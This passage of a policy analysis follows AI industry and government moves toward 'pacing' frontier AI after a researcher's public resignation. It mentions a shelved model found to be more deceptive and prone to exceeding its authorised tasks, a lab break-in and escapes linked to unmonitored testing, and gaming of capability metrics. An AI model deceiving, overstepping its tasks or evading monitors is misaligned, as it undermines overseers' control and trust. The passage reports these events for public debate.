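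In a post on 13 September, Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain fast, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因* (2026). He wanted the labs to do what they could themselves first, and thought they needed government help mainly with international coordination. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that he expected pacing to have downsides but thought they were worth accepting to maintain confidence in American companies.

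### The standards body

On 15 September OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set safety standards. The idea dated from July, when Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were in talks before Amodei's essay appeared. The talks may still have begun after Coxon's resignation, which came four days before the essay.

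AFP covered the announcement in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), which mentioned, as context, "two workers who resigned from major AI developers" and named Coxon and Bilal Chughtai. AFP used very similar wording a day later in its interview with Yoshua Bengio. This similarity is the best evidence of whom AFP meant in the interview, and it suggests two people rather than four.

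The model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Its power depends on the government, because federal law requires most brokers to join and a federal agency supervises it. The labs wanted federal oversight too, but the plan stalled when a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. By 24 September they were planning to go ahead without that oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported.

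*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan to launch a body with that tentative name by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had said how it would punish a company that broke the rules. If membership is voluntary, the least cautious lab could avoid any penalty by not joining.

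Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected for the opposite reason, accusing the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. A small company might be unable to afford the tests its larger rivals had designed, so the body could hold back its founders' competitors even if it failed to restrain the founders themselves.

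### Governments respond

AI share prices fell on Monday 14 September while investors considered the executives' calls for a slowdown. Donald Trump called warnings about AI "hoaxes" that day. According to 凤凰网, he compared people who fear AI with those who fear climate change, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them if strictly enforced. He was evidently answering the chief executives. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips for frontier training, called the predictions of doom "irresponsible" the same day, at a conference where Trump phoned him on stage.

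Ursula von der Leyen was more receptive. On 16 September she said she would invite the largest labs to discuss how Europe could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as RTL Today reported. Her wording comes from the title of the July letter, a title Amodei had also used for his essay. If Coxon influenced her, he probably did so by drawing attention to a campaign already under way.

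Six days later, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for national and international standards. Governments usually need more than two weeks to agree on a joint statement, so some of the work on the countries' statement had probably begun before Coxon resigned.

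Members of Congress responded directly to Coxon, but mostly with statements. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called Coxon's thread "scary as hell", paddo reports. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, was already drafting a bill to pause AI development, according to paddo, so Coxon cannot have prompted it. Coxon's support for a temporary ban may have made the bill easier to defend.

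Trump then moved somewhat closer to the companies' position. On 29 September, 15 days after his "hoaxes" remark, he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also welcomed White House efforts to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would be a very limited form of the international cooperation that Coxon and Bengio wanted.

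The Accord now has deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The most useful early test of the audits will be whether the auditors publish findings that a company wanted to keep private.

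The reason for Trump's change of position is unclear. His administration had been acting as a gatekeeper since April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Axios called the gatekeeper role unprecedented. The change was limited. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

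### What the companies had done by December

OpenAI went beyond statements by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed its next flagship by weeks.

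Anthropic kept its promise to bring in embedded evaluators. In November Amodei proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. The company was less consistent on legislation. A bill it had drafted leaked in October, and Mowshowitz judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

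AI kept advancing quickly despite promises to slow down. Amodei wrote in November that "now everything is happening faster" and that AI was surpassing people in one field after another. The promises may still have slowed progress, but nobody can observe how fast it would have been without them.

On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep such models internal. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would worsen the secrecy Joe Benton had complained about, and a lab could still use the models to build their successors. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

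Six days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with evidence of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, a yardstick that came from Pachocki. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the fragment that actually comes next at each of *N* points in a text, its perplexity is

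exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower is better. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, and a limit must have both qualities for rivals to check one another.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A lab could therefore stay under the limit while making its agents more capable through training that can also reward cheating.

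By early December the companies had begun to argue over how to measure a limit, a step they had not reached in September. They still had no binding agreement, and nobody outside the companies could force them to make one.

### Whether the resignations caused any of this

| What happened after Coxon resigned | Reason on record | Evidence of a link to the resignations |
|---|---|---|
| Altman says OpenAI may slow down | More capable models and recent escapes | Timing only |
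| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Self-improving AI and the Hugging Face break-in | Timing only; he told CNN the next day that he mostly agreed with Coxon |
| Standards body, 15 September | Hassabis's proposal in July | Timing only; the idea is older |
| Trump's "hoaxes" remark, 14 September | Executives' calls for regulation | Indirect at most |
| Von der Leyen's invitation, 16 September | Industry efforts at pacing | Indirect at most |
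| Cruz's "scary as hell" | Coxon's thread | Direct |
| Sanders's bill | Already in preparation | None for the decision to draft it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, late September | Poor results in alignment tests | None |
| White House Accord, 29 September | None stated | Timing only |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, 30 November | Keeping superintelligence under human control | None; nearly 12 weeks later |

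The people who cited Coxon offered only opinions, and those who took action gave other reasons. He may still have had some influence, since a chief executive has little to gain from admitting that a departing employee forced a decision. But earlier events support the official reasons. The heads of the labs made no comparable calls for pacing after Jan Leike resigned in 2024 or after Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026. The employees' letter and the training pauses came within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, before any of the September warnings. An incident was evidently enough to make the companies act without a famous resignation.

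Coxon may still have affected the timing. Within eight days of his first post, three chief executives had called for a slowdown, three labs had announced joint work on standards, and von der Leyen had invited the labs to talks. It seems unlikely that all this would have happened in the same week if he had quietly changed jobs. However, METR had published its investigation of the break-in on 26 August, and Pachocki had called for caution two days before Coxon posted, so other pressures were also growing. Messages between executives from 8 to 12 September would be the best evidence of his influence.

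### Whether resigning in public helps

Coxon gave his colleagues an occasion to speak and forced their employer to respond. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks said under their own names what Coxon claimed executives would say only in private, and Amodei had to answer for it on television. The seven posts also drew reactions from politicians who would never read a technical report. A resignation that costs the employee money is more believable than a letter signed by people who keep their jobs. Coxon may have made it harder for the companies to abandon the steps they had already taken, even if he didn't prompt any of them.

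Paddo argued on 13 September that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". Anthropic has since let the evaluators in, but Amodei had promised to do so in an essay that cites other reasons. He still rejects a temporary ban.

People who defend staying can point out that insiders took nearly every step that slowed a lab down. Employees who had not resigned wrote the July letter, which Nolan connects with the training pauses. Somebody at OpenAI had to run the alignment tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, report an unwelcome result, and persuade the company's leaders to cancel the release. If the people willing to do this leave, the next model may face easier tests.

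OpenAI's history gives this argument some support. Daniel Kokotajlo said that about half of its AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, and two years later OpenAI did not switch on its monitors for the test that led to the break-in. The mistake may have had nothing to do with the departures, but one would expect mistakes like it from a company short of cautious people.

The effect of a resignation depends on how close the decisions are. Suppose ten people vote on whether to release a model, and six want to hold it back. If two of the six resign and less worried colleagues replace them, the release goes ahead by six votes to four. But if only two of the ten were worried, they would lose every vote, and could do more good by leaving and telling the public why. Labs don't decide by vote, but a senior safety researcher whose objections sometimes succeed gives up more influence by resigning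 than one whom managers always overrule.

Coxon, a recently hired capabilities researcher, gave up very little influence over safety decisions by leaving, while Benton gave up more as head of a safety team. He and Josh Engels may recover some of it at METR, because embedded evaluators can see inside a lab without depending on it for their salaries. But evaluators cannot cancel a release, so they still need someone inside the company who will act on their findings.
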